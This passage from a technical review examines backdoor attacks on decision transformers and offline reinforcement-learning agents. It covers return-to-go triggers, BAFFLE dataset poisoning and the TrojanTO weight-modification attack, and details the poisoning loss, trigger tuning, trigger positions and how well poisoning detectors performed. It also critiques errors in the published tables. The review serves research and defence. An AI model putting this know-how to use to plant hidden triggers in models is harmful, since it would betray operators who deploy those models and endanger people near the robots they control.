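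A cost token gives an attacker another possible place for a trigger, and a driving attack covered in a later section targets this architecture. Risky behaviour is again hard to interpret, because raising the budget should permit more of it in a clean model, and an unfamiliar combination of return and budget can cause violations without any backdoor. A tester would need to vary the tokens together, because a trigger could be an unusual pairing of two ordinary values.

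### When relabelled returns change the action

Work on robustness provides better evidence that return labels can control an action. In *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer*, Tang, Marques and colleagues (2024) consider games in which an opponent responds to the agent's move. In their simplest example, the agent has two opening moves, and either can earn the top return of 6 if the opponent plays badly. Against a perfect opponent, the first move earns 0 and the second earns 1. A decision transformer trained on random play and conditioned on a return of 6 doesn't consistently choose the safer second move, because both moves sometimes earn 6 in the training data.

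Tang and colleagues replace each recorded return-to-go with an estimate of what the move would earn if the opponent played its best response and the agent played well afterwards. They then train a decision transformer largely as usual. The recorded moves are unchanged, but requesting a high return now leads the model to choose the second move.

The way these labels are calculated can also change which move they favour. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (Tang, Cheng and Kumar, 2025), a follow-up, describes a game with chance events. Against the opponent's best reply, one move pays 5 with 90% probability and 15 with 10% probability, an average of 6. The alternatives always pay 8. The earlier method can overvalue the risky move because of the rare 15, while labels that average over chance favour the certain 8.

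These small games show that changing the returns alone can change the chosen action, but they don't demonstrate a backdoor, because they have accurate labels and complete coverage of the possible moves. Dai and colleagues found no such effect when they varied the rewards in their attack, but every poisoned example also contained a trigger in the state, so the model could predict the target action from the state with little use of the return-to-go. In Tang and colleagues' game, both opening moves start from the same state, and only the return label indicates which to choose.

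### Would such a trigger work?

The same reasoning suggests that a clean model's insensitivity to the token is only weak evidence against a return-to-go trigger. In ordinary data, recent states and actions may already reveal how well the agent is doing, so the return-to-go adds little. If an attacker makes it the only clue to the target action, training will reward the model for using it. Suppose a fraction p of otherwise identical examples contain the trigger value and the target action a†, while the rest contain the ordinary action a. A model that starts to distinguish them can reduce its average squared error by up to

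p · (1 − p) · (a† − a)²

If a is 0.2 and a† is 1, the reduction is 0.058 when p is 10% but only 0.006 when p is 1%. Training with a rare trigger would therefore do little to make the model attend to a token it otherwise barely uses.

The return-to-go token is useful to an attacker partly because it is a single number that appears at every step and has the same role in every task, whereas the numbers in a state differ from robot to robot. An attacker can also choose a trigger value that users rarely request. A 20-step window holds 20 returns-to-go, so a changed request soon affects all of them.

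A return-to-go token encodes a single number, which limits its use as a trigger. The token passes through a linear layer, so nearby values have similar initial vectors. For a backdoor to activate at 3,100 but not at 3,000 or 3,200, the later layers would have to learn a sharp exception. An extreme value would be easier to distinguish, but an operator can block it by accepting only requested returns within an approved range. A state trigger can combine several numbers and is harder to exclude with one limit.

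A return-to-go trigger seems feasible in a model that uses the token, but less practical than a state trigger for most attackers. The main obstacle is probably access to the token at deployment, though a service that lets users choose the requested return would remove much of that obstacle.

A controlled comparison could test whether a model learns a return-to-go trigger. Researchers would train matched models on clean data, data with a state trigger, and data with a return-to-go trigger, using the same target action and number of poisoned examples for both triggers. They would also train models on the same unusual returns-to-go paired with the original actions, to separate the effect of unfamiliar values from that of the backdoor. They would then test all the models over the same range of requested returns and measure attack success relative to the clean model at each one.

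The comparison should include ordinary decision transformers and designs that follow the requested return closely, such as Q-Align DT, as well as datasets with narrow and wide ranges of returns. If only the designs that follow the requested return closely learned the return-to-go trigger, better control over performance would also make models more vulnerable to this attack. Ordinary decision transformers usually neglect the return-to-go token, but that would not protect them if they learned the trigger equally well.

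## Experiments that poison the training dataset

Return-to-go triggers remain hypothetical, but researchers have trained decision transformers on datasets with triggers hidden in the states. Dai and colleagues used the method from *BAFFLE* to do this as a baseline for their own attack. Averaged over three architectures, six tasks and three target actions, the poisoned models output the target action in 37% of triggered tests. However, the rate was 86% for one target action and 11% for another, so the low average may reflect the choice of target more than the type of model.

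### BAFFLE's attack on offline learners

An attacker who wants to lower an agent's return first has to know which actions are bad. In *BAFFLE*, the attacker has the dataset but no simulator to test actions in, so they train a second agent on the same data to minimise its return. Ideally, this agent would run backwards as fast as it can on HalfCheetah and leave its lane as soon as possible on a simulated driving task. Picking the recorded actions with the lowest rewards doesn't work well, because the data usually comes from reasonably competent policies, and even their worst actions may be harmless.

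Training the weak agent to minimise reward suits offline learning better than online learning. In a live simulator, the agent would make the robot fall over at once and learn little about how to fail from any other position. Recordings from several policies cover many more states, so the agent can learn a bad action for each of them.

The attacker then writes the weak agent's actions into the poisoned steps, along with the trigger and a high reward. For the robots, the trigger changes three numbers in the state. For a camera image, it can be a white square covering 1% of the picture.

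*BAFFLE* tested nine offline learners on three robot tasks and a driving task, with 10% of each dataset altered. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents lost an average of 3.4% of their normal return. When the trigger appeared for 20 timesteps, about 5% of an episode, they lost 63.2%, 53.9% and 64.7% on the robot tasks and 47.4% on the driving task. Showing the trigger for 20 consecutive timesteps did more harm than showing it at 20 separate ones. Higher poisoning rates reduced performance without the trigger more, which gives the attacker a reason to stop at around 10%.

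The backdoors were also hard to remove. After further training on clean data, the agents' return in the presence of the trigger rose by 8.1%, 3.4% and 1.2% on three tasks and fell by 0.9% on the fourth. Two methods that look for traces of poisoned examples in a network's internal activity also did poorly, with average F1 scores between 0.07 and 0.34 across the four tasks, where a perfect detector would score 1.

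*CS-GBA* reports that altering a smaller share of the data, 5%, is enough for effective attacks on conservative value-based methods such as CQL. So there is good evidence that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a value-based learner through the dataset alone. This evidence concerns policy-level backdoors, though, and *BAFFLE*'s division of offline learners into value-based, policy-based and actor-critic methods has no category for sequence models.

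### The same attack on decision transformers

Dai and colleagues turned this into an action-level attack by replacing the weak agent's varied actions with a single target action. They altered 10% of the trajectories. For HalfCheetah and Walker2d, they describe adding the trigger to the states of each chosen trajectory and changing its actions to the target.

The experiments used three targets. The first has a 1 in every component. The second is a rising series that begins 0, 0.1, 0.2. The third is a fixed list of random numbers that begins 0.497, 0.695, −0.711. The table gives the results for each architecture, averaged over the six tasks and three training runs.

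| Architecture | ASR, all ones | ASR, rising series | ASR, fixed random | Mean ASR | Mean BTP | Mean combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | 0.888 | 0.180 | 0.222 | 0.430 | 0.719 | 0.313 |
| Graph Decision Transformer | 0.852 | 0.016 | 0.020 | 0.296 | 0.813 | 0.309 |
| Decision ConvFormer | 0.846 | 0.142 | 0.156 | 0.381 | 0.844 | 0.405 |
| Mean | 0.862 | 0.112 | 0.133 | 0.369 | 0.792 | 0.342 |

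Dai and colleagues give two incompatible sets of results for the decision transformer with the all-ones target, so its figure for that target is probably too high. Some of the unaffected results are clear successes, however. On the Pen task, the poisoned decision transformer output the all-ones action in 94% of triggered tests and lost none of its normal performance. The Graph Decision Transformer did the same in over 99% of tests. An attacker can therefore backdoor these models without touching the training process or the weights.

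The attack mostly failed with the other two targets. For the rising series, the success rate was below 1% in half of the 18 combinations of architecture and task. One combination, the decision transformer on Kitchen, had a rate of about 95% and contributed nearly half of the average. The attack's design does not explain why Kitchen was so much easier.

The poisoning also harmed normal behaviour more than it had in the original experiments. The mean BTP of 0.792 is a loss of about 21%, compared with 3.4% for the nine learners in *BAFFLE*. The extra tasks don't explain the gap, because the loss on the three walking and hopping robots alone was also about 21%, or 13% if the decision transformer's doubtful figures are corrected. A victim who compared the model's return with published scores would have a fair chance of noticing the loss.

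### The effect of the target action

In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues compared six target actions. They used the dataset-poisoning attack for HalfCheetah and Walker2d but their own, stronger attack for Hopper, so the Hopper results aren't comparable with the other two.

| Target action | Hopper, ASR (their own attack) | HalfCheetah, ASR (dataset poisoning) | Walker2d, ASR (dataset poisoning) |
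|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in every component | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| −1 in every component | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0 in every component | 0.513 | 0.777 | 0.110 |
| Rising series | 0.513 | 0.507 | 0.413 |
| Fixed random | 0.413 | 0.420 | 0.243 |
| Alternating 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.435 | 0.160 | 0.253 |

Both attacks succeeded almost every time with the two targets at the edge of the allowed range. No other target reached an 80% success rate on any task.

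A likely explanation is that control networks often end with a function like tanh, which turns any number into one between −1 and 1. With a tolerance of 0.1, the network can hit a target of 1 by feeding tanh any number above about 1.47. To hit a target of 0.3, it has to feed in a number between about 0.20 and 0.42. Any policy that ends in tanh has this room to overshoot, including many that value-based learners train.

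Distance from the edge doesn't fully explain the success rates. The all-zeros action succeeded in 78% of tests on HalfCheetah and 11% on Walker2d, although both robots have six controlled joints and 17 numbers in the state. The number of action components doesn't predict the results either. In the main comparison, dataset poisoning succeeded in 42% of tests on Pen, whose actions have 24 components, but only 27% on HalfCheetah and 28% on Walker2d. Perhaps a model that has learned the link between trigger and target tends to get all the components right, while one that hasn't gets most of them wrong. In that case, the earlier calculation for Pen, which assumed independent errors, would exaggerate the difficulty.

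The rising series may have been an impossible target on Pen. If it continues in steps of 0.1, 13 of its 24 components exceed the upper limit of 1, and the last reaches 2.3. All three attacks that Dai and colleagues compared had a success rate of zero for this target on Pen, against every architecture, yet two of them hit the random target there in at least 98% of tests on the decision transformer. Leaving Pen out would raise the dataset-poisoning average for the rising series only from 11% to 13%, so this flaw doesn't account for the low score.

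These results make any success rate for a single target hard to interpret. According to Dai and colleagues, earlier attacks on agents commonly used the all-ones action, and a test with that target alone would have shown the dataset-poisoning attack working in 86% of cases. But an attacker may not need full torque at every joint. Making a robot arm release an object, for example, might take a moderate movement in one joint and none in the others.

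### Poisoning more of the data

An attacker who publishes an entire dataset can poison as much of it as they like, so Dai and colleagues tried poisoning rates from 10% to 90%. We can infer that they used the decision transformer and the all-ones target action, because the combined scores at 10% match those in the main comparison to three decimal places.

| Task and measure | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
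|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ASR | 0.623 | 0.907 | 0.960 | 0.967 | 1.000 |
| Hopper, BTP | 0.986 | 0.955 | 0.972 | 0.890 | 0.848 |
| HalfCheetah, ASR | 0.093 | 0.203 | 0.227 | 0.300 | 0.177 |
| HalfCheetah, BTP | 0.930 | 0.938 | 0.945 | 0.925 | 0.892 |
| Walker2d, ASR | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.030 | 0.267 | 1.000 |
| Walker2d, BTP | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.933 | 0.542 | 0.064 |

On Hopper, the backdoor improved as the share of poisoned data rose to about half, where the combined score peaked at 0.965. Even with 90% of the data poisoned, the model kept 85% of its normal return.

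The 100% attack success rate for Walker2d in the last column doesn't indicate a working backdoor. The model had lost 94% of its normal return, probably because it output something close to the target action all the time. If it didn't distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones and predicted their weighted average, an ordinary action of 0.2 and a target of 1 would give 0.92, which might well count as a success. The attack success rate can't reveal this failure because it covers only tests with the trigger. Measuring how often the model outputs the target action without the trigger could reveal it, but Dai and colleagues don't report that figure.

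The attack's success rate on HalfCheetah never rose above 30% at any poisoning rate tested. Normal performance stayed near or above 0.9 even when 90% of trajectories had been replaced with ones that applied full torque at every joint.

### A conflict in the published figures

The 10% column should agree with the main comparison, which used the same poisoning rate. The combined scores do agree, but the values of the two measures used to calculate them are swapped.

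| Task | ASR and BTP in the poisoning-rate experiment | ASR and BTP in the main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.623 and 0.986 | 0.986 and 0.623 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.093 and 0.930 | 0.930 and 0.093 |
| Walker2d | 0.000 and 0.983 | 0.983 and 0.000 |

The two versions describe opposite outcomes. On Walker2d, either the backdoor never worked and the robot walked normally, or the backdoor nearly always worked and the robot could no longer walk. The combined score is the same in both cases because a harmonic mean doesn't depend on the order of the two numbers, so this kind of error is easy to miss when checking the totals.

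Dai and colleagues presented the work at ICLR in 2026. The conflict appears in both an earlier version of the paper and the later one. Their code is public, so someone could resolve the conflict by repeating the three experiments.

Until then, the figures from the poisoning-rate experiment look more believable, because they show that more poison generally means more successful attacks and worse normal behaviour. If the labels in that experiment were swapped, a Walker2d model trained on 90% poisoned data would walk perfectly and not respond to the trigger, while one trained on 10% would be unable to walk. The results for the other targets in the main comparison also support the poisoning-rate figures. With the rising series and the random target, the poisoned decision transformer had a BTP of at least 0.92 on HalfCheetah and 0.86 on Walker2d. It would be odd if the same amount of poison had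 destroyed its normal behaviour only when the target was all ones.

The experiment with six targets must have used a different set-up from the main comparison. With the rising series as the target, dataset poisoning succeeded in 51% of its tests on HalfCheetah and 41% on Walker2d, while no architecture in the main comparison exceeded 4% on either task. Swapping ASR and BTP can't explain that gap. The difference in set-up weakens the experiment's apparent support for the opposite reading, which comes from success rates of 100% on HalfCheetah and 99% on Walker2d when the dataset was poisoned with the all-ones target.

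The trigger may explain the difference. Dai and colleagues put it in the eighth, ninth and tenth numbers of the state in the six-target experiment, then moved it to the first three for later experiments. They also list five sets of trigger values without saying which one they used. In a separate experiment with the rising series and the same positions, trigger values tuned by their method succeeded in 56% and 37% of tests, and the values from *BAFFLE* succeeded in none. The rates of 51% and 41% look much more like those of the tuned values. The six-target experiment also lasted 20,000 training steps, compared with 100,000 in the standard settings for these models, and has no BTP figures. Its models may have output the all-ones action with or without the trigger.

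The main comparison appears to contain a second error. For the Decision ConvFormer with the all-ones target, dataset poisoning has the same results as another baseline, which adjusts the trigger and the model together. All three measures match to three decimal places on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Two different attacks are very unlikely to produce the same nine numbers, so one set is probably a copy of the other.

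Correcting the exchanged figures would lower the mean success rate of dataset poisoning from 36.9% to 32.9% and raise the mean BTP from 0.792 to 0.832. The decision transformer's success rate would fall from 43% to 31%, and it would no longer be the architecture with the highest rate. If the duplicated figures for the Decision ConvFormer also belong to the other baseline, the true overall mean success rate could be between 28% and 34%.

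The choice of target action still makes a large difference under either correction. The mean for the all-ones target would be 74% after the exchange, and between 61% and 77% if the duplicated figures are also wrong, which is far above the 11% and 13% for the other two targets. The conflict also doesn't change the practical result for the decision transformer on HalfCheetah and Walker2d in this comparison. With 10% of the data poisoned and the all-ones target, the attacker got either a model with a useless backdoor or one that nobody would deploy.

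### Exact actions or sequence modelling?

The comparison between targets keeps the architecture, training loss and share of poisoned data the same. If training on sequences prevented this kind of backdoor, the all-ones target should have failed along with the others. It succeeded in most cases, so much of the difficulty must come from producing an exact action in the interior of the range.

That might be just as difficult for a value-based learner. Nobody appears to have trained one on the same poisoned data and scored it on the same measure, and the results in *BAFFLE* aren't comparable because an attack can score well on its measure much more easily. Suppose the trigger leads a HalfCheetah policy to apply most, but not all, of the backward torque that the weak agent would apply. The robot may still run backwards and lose most of its return, which *BAFFLE* would record as a severe loss.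 Dai and colleagues would count the same action as a failure. Their 37% is therefore no evidence that decision transformers are more robust than the nine learners that lost around half their return or more. Those nine included behaviour cloning, a close relative of the decision transformer.

The trigger also lasted longer in *BAFFLE* (20 steps) than in Dai and colleagues' experiments (one step). A 20-step trigger would eventually fill a 20-step context window, while a single triggered step leaves 19 ordinary states in it.

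That difference may matter a lot for a model with a memory. With half of the Walker2d data poisoned, the model still walked almost normally, with a BTP of 0.933. It must have been able to recognise clean input, or it would have blended ordinary actions with full torque. Yet a trigger in the newest state produced the target action in only 3% of tests. If the poisoning-rate figures are right, the model distinguished clean from poisoned data mostly by something other than the newest state.

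The model may be copying earlier actions instead of learning the trigger. If every action in a poisoned trajectory is the target action, a model can predict all but the first by copying the previous one, without learning what the trigger means. At test time, the previous action is an ordinary one, so copying it produces another ordinary action. A policy that sees only the current state can't copy earlier actions and has to rely on the trigger. This would be an effect of sequence modelling, unrelated to rewards. It can't happen in every case, though, because the Hopper model responded to the trigger in 96% of tests at the same poisoning rate.

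An attacker could remove the shortcut by poisoning single steps in otherwise ordinary trajectories, which would also match the conditions at deployment. Dai and colleagues tried a similar change in their own attack, in which the attacker controls training. Putting the trigger in one state per window instead of every state raised the mean success rate from 53% to 72%. Nearly all of the gain came from the Graph Decision Transformer and the Decision ConvFormer. The success rate against the ordinary decision transformer rose only from 70% to 71%, so it is uncertain how much the same change would help a dataset poisoner attack that model.

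## Experiments that modify a trained model

An attacker who poisons a dataset can't control how the victim trains on it, but one who has the finished model can choose the loss, pick the training examples, tune the trigger to suit the model and check the result before releasing it. Dai and colleagues designed their own attack, TrojanTO, for the second kind of attacker. They tested it on the same architectures, tasks and target actions as dataset poisoning. TrojanTO's mean attack success rate was 72%, compared with 37% for dataset poisoning, and its models kept 91% of their normal return, compared with 79%. The attack worked almost every time in some cases and almost never in others.

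### What the attacker needs

TrojanTO is a post-training attack, so it needs ten trajectories and write access to the weights, but not the original training data. The attacker must also be able to alter the model's observations at deployment. *BACKDOORL* (2021), an earlier attack on agents that play competitive games, likewise relies on users who trust a finished model, in this case a policy they download from a developer or pay the developer to train. These users can spot an odd program structure but can't detect a backdoor by reading the network's parameters.

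Dai and colleagues suggest that the attacker collect the ten trajectories by running the model, which would look like the few test episodes people often run after loading a model. In their experiments, they drew the trajectories at random from the original dataset to stand in for these runs.

Using recordings from the dataset instead of the model's own may have made the attack look less stealthy than it would be. If the model had produced the recordings itself, its predictions would already match the recorded actions, and training on clean copies would preserve its behaviour. Recordings from the dataset come from other policies, some of them worse than the model, so training on ten of them pulls the model towards those policies' behaviour. But a model's own runs probably cover fewer situations, and the experiments don't show which effect is larger.

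### The two-part loss

The attacker draws windows of up to 20 steps from the ten trajectories and makes two copies of each. One copy stays clean. In the other, the attacker adds the trigger to the newest state and asks for the target action a† at that step. The loss is

loss = ‖â(triggered window) − a†‖² + λ · (1/K) · Σₜ ‖âₜ(clean window) − aₜ‖²

The first term of the loss covers only the triggered step. The second is the ordinary training loss on the clean copy, weighted by λ. The returns-to-go stay as recorded because changing the rewards had made no difference.

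Giving the triggered step its own term makes it count for much more. Suppose the model outputs 0.2 where the attacker wants 1, a squared error of 0.64. As one of 20 steps in an ordinary window, the triggered step would add 0.64/20, or 0.032, to the average. With its own term, it adds the full 0.64. This change raised attack success on the three walking and hopping tasks and reduced normal performance only slightly, with BTP falling from 0.938 to 0.916.

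The attacker wants the backdoored model to act like the original on clean input, but the second part of the loss trains it to imitate the recorded trajectories. The difference would hardly matter with thousands of trajectories, but with only ten, the model can overfit to a few poor runs and get much worse at its task.

### Choosing the trajectories

Dai and colleagues therefore discard trajectories below a minimum length. On Hopper and Walker2d, an episode ends when the robot falls, so a short trajectory is usually a failure. They compared this filter with choosing trajectories at random and with a deliberately bad method, choosing the shortest ones, using the all-ones target. The table gives the combined score of ASR and BTP.

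| Trajectories used | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.130 | 0.970 | 0.401 |
| Random | 0.344 | 0.969 | 0.943 |
| Filtered by length | 0.670 | 0.972 | 0.993 |

The choice mattered a great deal on Hopper but made no difference on HalfCheetah, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps and length therefore carries no information. Even the filtered score on Hopper is well below the 0.935 that the same attack achieved in the main comparison, which suggests that the score depends heavily on which ten trajectories the attacker draws.

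Trajectory length is a poor guide to quality in tasks where finishing quickly is good. In AntMaze, a long trajectory may come from a robot that wandered the maze before finding its goal. Removing the length filter there raised the mean success rate from 40% to 71%, although BTP fell from 0.90 to 0.81. On Kitchen, the decision transformer kept 85% of its normal return without the filter and only 46% with it, at about the same success rate. An attacker who can run the task could avoid this problem by ranking trajectories by return instead.

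### Poisoning a single step

The triggered copy contains the trigger in only one state, to match the model's input at deployment. A decision transformer predicts from a whole window, so the states around the trigger are part of the pattern it learns.

In a four-step window, T stands for a state with the trigger and c for a clean one. If the attacker puts the trigger in every state, the model trains on the histories T, TT, TTT and TTTT, because the causal mask lets each prediction draw on the current state and the earlier ones. At deployment the attacker inserts the trigger once, in the middle of a normal run, so the model receives cccT, which was not in its training data. The model may have learned to output the target action only after several triggered states in a row, and nothing in its training would have corrected that. If the attacker poisons only the newest state, the model receives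 cccT in both training and deployment. A policy that takes only the current state as input avoids the mismatch under either poisoning method, because its input is always T when the trigger is present.

Dai and colleagues call this technique batch poisoning. The table shows how much it raised the success rate against each architecture.

| Architecture | ASR, trigger in every state | ASR, trigger in one state |
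|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | 0.701 | 0.713 |
| Graph Decision Transformer | 0.312 | 0.631 |
| Decision ConvFormer | 0.571 | 0.814 |

(A summary of these results in the paper swaps the labels of the last two architectures, so the figures here follow the results for individual tasks.) Some gains were very large. On Kitchen, the success rate rose from 17% to 89% for the Graph Decision Transformer and from 36% to 96% for the Decision ConvFormer. For the ordinary decision transformer, it rose from 75% to 99% on Walker2d but fell from 51% to 36% on Hopper, which offset most of the gain.

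The Decision ConvFormer's design may explain part of this. Its fixed filters span two timesteps, so when every training state has the trigger, they always receive two triggered states in training but only one at deployment. An attention layer can learn to rely on the current state alone, which would make the decision transformer less sensitive to the mismatch. This doesn't explain why the Graph Decision Transformer, which also uses attention, gained even more.

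### Tuning the trigger and the weights together

The attacker can also adjust the trigger's values while retraining the model. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (Pang, Ji and colleagues, 2019) introduced this idea for image classifiers. An attacker can make a classifier give a chosen wrong answer by changing either the image or the model. Larger changes to the image are easier to see, and larger changes to the model cause more errors on other images. The paper's method, input model co-optimisation (IMC), alternates between improving the image with the model fixed and retraining the model on the new image. It usually settles within 20 rounds.

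Altering the image and altering the model reinforced each other in the experiments. On photographs of skin lesions, with each kind of change limited to 0.2 on its scale, altering only the image produced about 25% confidence in the wrong answer, and altering only the model produced about 40%. The joint method produced more than 80%.

Their explanation is geometric. To misclassify an image by changing only the model, the attacker has to bend the boundary between two classes until it reaches the image, and everything else inside the bulge changes class as well. If the image moves a tenth of the way towards the boundary, the bulge needs only nine-tenths of its height. Pang and colleagues treat the bulge as a cap cut from a sphere. When the cap is shallow, its volume in d dimensions is roughly proportional to its height raised to the power (d + 1)/2, so the remaining damage is

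0.9^((d + 1)/2)

of the original. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and almost nothing remains. For a robot state with 17 numbers, 39% remains. By this reasoning, joint tuning should help less with robots than with images, although the analogy is loose because a continuous action has no boundary between classes.

Dai and colleagues similarly alternate between updating the trigger and updating the model. In the trigger phase, the attacker keeps the weights fixed and moves each of the trigger's numbers by a small set amount in the direction that brings the output closer to the target action. A running average of past gradients keeps the direction steady, and fixed bounds limit the values. In the model phase, the attacker keeps the trigger fixed and updates the weights using the two-part loss. Halfway through training, the attacker stops changing the trigger and trains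 only the weights, so that the model has time to learn the trigger's final form. In the Hopper set-up they describe, the phases switched every 1,000 steps for the first 10,000 steps.

How often the attacker alternates affected the results. The next table averages them over the three architectures, three target actions, and three walking and hopping tasks.

| Number of alternations | ASR | BTP |
|---|---|---|
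| None (trigger first, then weights) | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.53 | 0.82 |

With no alternation, the attacker tunes the trigger against the clean model and can't adapt it afterwards. Two rounds give nearly all of the benefit. Results with 10,000 rounds are worse than with none, probably because the trigger keeps changing before the model has learned to respond to it.

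### Results

Dai and colleagues used three random seeds for each combination of architecture, task and target action, for a total of 162 attacked models per method. Their baselines were dataset poisoning and an adapted version of IMC.

| Attack | Mean ASR | Mean BTP | Mean combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset poisoning | 0.369 | 0.792 | 0.342 |
| IMC | 0.575 | 0.853 | 0.551 |
| TrojanTO | 0.719 | 0.914 | 0.701 |

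The comparison with IMC is more informative, because both attackers retrain the model and tune the trigger. TrojanTO's advantage of 14 percentage points in success should therefore come mostly from filtering the trajectories, poisoning a single step and alternating between retraining and tuning at a better pace. Under IMC with the all-ones target, the decision transformer lost its entire normal return on Hopper and Walker2d, and these two results account for more than half of the difference in mean BTP. They may be misprints, with ASR and BTP exchanged as in the dataset-poisoning figures for this model and target. Exchanging IMC's ASR and BTP on all three walking and hopping tasks would lower its success rate to about 55% and raise its BTP to about 0.88, but TrojanTO would still be ahead on both.

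The table below gives TrojanTO's ASR and BTP, in that order, for each task. One BTP exceeds 1, although the paper describes a cap of 1.

| Task | Decision transformer | Graph Decision Transformer | Decision ConvFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.362 / 0.882 | 0.508 / 0.766 | 0.931 / 0.854 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.000 / 0.982 | 0.967 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Walker2d | 0.990 / 0.926 | 0.418 / 1.089 | 0.995 / 0.982 |
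| AntMaze | 0.296 / 0.843 | 0.334 / 0.963 | 0.572 / 0.884 |
| Kitchen | 0.969 / 0.455 | 0.889 / 0.887 | 0.960 / 0.982 |
| Pen | 0.661 / 1.000 | 0.667 / 0.976 | 0.428 / 0.984 |

Success rates also vary widely within these averages. The 36% for the decision transformer on Hopper is an average of 100% for the all-ones target, 2% for the rising series and 7% for the random action. Of the 54 combinations of architecture, task and target, 33 had a success rate of at least 90% and 12 had one below 15%. An attacker who needed a specific action would have to test whether the attack worked for it. This is less of a problem for someone who holds the model than for someone who can only poison the dataset, because the model holder can test the backdoor and start again if it fails.

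The target action still made a large difference. The success rate was 98% for all ones, 55% for the rising series and 63% for the random action. Three of the failures are success rates of 0% for the rising series on Pen, where the target probably lies outside the range of possible actions. Without them, TrojanTO's overall success rate would be 76% and IMC's 61%. The random action on AntMaze succeeded in none of the tests on two architectures and in 5% on the third, even though its eight components are all within range.

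On Kitchen, the damaged decision transformer kept 46% of its normal return. A victim who had the original scores would notice the drop, but others might not. The model's return fell from 1.39 to about 0.63, which was still higher than the 0.58 and 0.46 earned by clean models of the other two architectures.

### What each component contributes

To separate the effects of the three techniques, Dai and colleagues removed them one at a time.

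| Version of the attack | ASR | BTP | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.719 | 0.914 | 0.701 |
| Without trajectory filtering | 0.678 | 0.850 | 0.657 |
| With the trigger in every state | 0.528 | 0.836 | 0.517 |
| Without alternation | 0.507 | 0.911 | 0.517 |

Alternation mainly makes the backdoor work, since removing it lowers attack success by 21 points and barely reduces normal performance. Filtering mainly protects normal performance. Poisoning a single step improves both attack success and normal performance, perhaps because a model trained on windows full of triggers learns from many histories that never occur in practice.

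The averages are only a rough guide to any single case. Against the ordinary decision transformer, alternation was by far the most valuable technique. Without it, the success rate fell from 71% to 44%, while putting the trigger in every state instead of a single step lowered it by only one point. Against the other two architectures, the attack needed both techniques. The single poisoned step, which is the part of the attack that deals with sequences, therefore contributed least against the ordinary decision transformer.

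### Which numbers in the state to change

TrojanTO's trigger changes three numbers in the state, following *BAFFLE*. Which three it changes can determine whether the attack works at all. Dai and colleagues tried several sets of three numbers, with the rising series as the target.

| Positions in the state | HalfCheetah, ASR | Walker2d, ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.915 | 0.880 |
| 5, 6, 7 | 0.435 | 0.047 |
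| 8, 9, 10 | 0.480 | 0.569 |
| 10, 12, 16 | 0.000 | 0.200 |
| 1, 10, 14 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| All 17 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

These results follow no simple rule. For both robots, the first eight numbers are heights and angles and the other nine are speeds. Changing positions 5 to 7 worked much less well than changing positions 1 to 3, although both sets are heights and angles. Changing every number never worked, although it should make the trigger easier to recognise.

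To predict good trigger positions without running the attack, Dai and colleagues tried Grad-CAM, a method for showing which parts of an image a classifier relies on. It measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each part of the input. On Walker2d it ranked positions 1, 15 and 6 (counting from 0) as the most influential and 13, 0 and 4 as the least. Triggers in either set did worse than triggers in randomly chosen positions. They also tried a measure based on the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a network's outputs shift together during training. Earlier work had linked the kernel to success in fine-tuning, but the measure did not correlate significantly with the backdoor's success.

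One reason may be that the positions work in combination. Position 1 belongs to the best set in the table and to one of the worst, so no score for position 1 alone could predict both results. According to *UBA-ORL*, an attack on online learners called TooBadRL chooses positions by Shapley values, which average each position's contribution over many combinations. This partly accounts for interactions but still gives each position a single score. An attacker could instead try every set of three positions. A state with 17 numbers has 680 such sets, but Kitchen's 59 numbers allow 32,509.

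After this test on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, Dai and colleagues used positions 1, 2 and 3 in their later experiments. The decision transformer had success rates of 100% and 99% on those two robots, but only 36% on Hopper and 30% on AntMaze, where they hadn't tested these positions. Searching for better positions on each task might raise the low figures. But Kitchen reached 97% without a search, so the choice of positions can't explain all of the variation.

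### Which values to give them

The values matter as much as the positions. Dai and colleagues fixed the positions at 8, 9 and 10, kept the rising series as the target and compared five sets of values. They held each set constant and used the rest of their method without tuning the trigger further.

| Source of the values | HalfCheetah values | ASR | Walker2d values | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | 0.479, 3.127, 4.433 | 0.000 | −4.111, 2.209, −0.837 | 0.617 |
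| *BAFFLE* | 4.561, −0.060, −0.114 | 0.000 | 2.022, −0.210, −0.374 | 0.000 |
| State recorded with the action nearest the target | 1.953, −0.264, −1.665 | 0.000 | 1.536, −0.033, 2.571 | 0.000 |
| Tuned on the model | −5.650, 6.800, −8.510 | 0.557 | −3.750, −9.800, −9.800 | 0.367 |
| Far outside the normal range | −100, 100, 100 | 0.000 | −100, 100, 100 | 0.000 |

Only the tuned trigger values worked on both robots, though a hand-chosen trigger did better on Walker2d. Tuning therefore reliably finds a usable trigger, but not necessarily the best one.

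The approach in the third row was sensible but failed. If the model already associates certain state values with an action close to the target, it should have less to learn. But those values also occur in ordinary running, where the clean part of the loss trains the model to produce ordinary actions, and the two objectives may conflict. The failure in the last row is harder to explain, because a state that contains −100 and 100 should be the easiest to recognise. Such large inputs may make the output change so much with each weight update that training never converges.

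The tuned values are unusual enough that an operator could look for them. The Walker2d simulator caps speeds at 10 in either direction, so two readings of −9.8 in the same step are close to the limit. A program that rejected implausible readings, or sudden jumps from one step to the next, might block this trigger. An attacker could make the trigger harder to detect by narrowing the bounds on the values, but this would lower the attack's success rate by an unknown amount.

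*CS-GBA* argues that the penalties in conservative value-based methods such as CQL suppress triggers that rely on extreme or unfamiliar values. A decision transformer has no such penalty. Even in those methods, the penalty applies only while the victim is training, so it would not hinder an attacker who modifies a finished model using a different loss.

### Noise on the trigger

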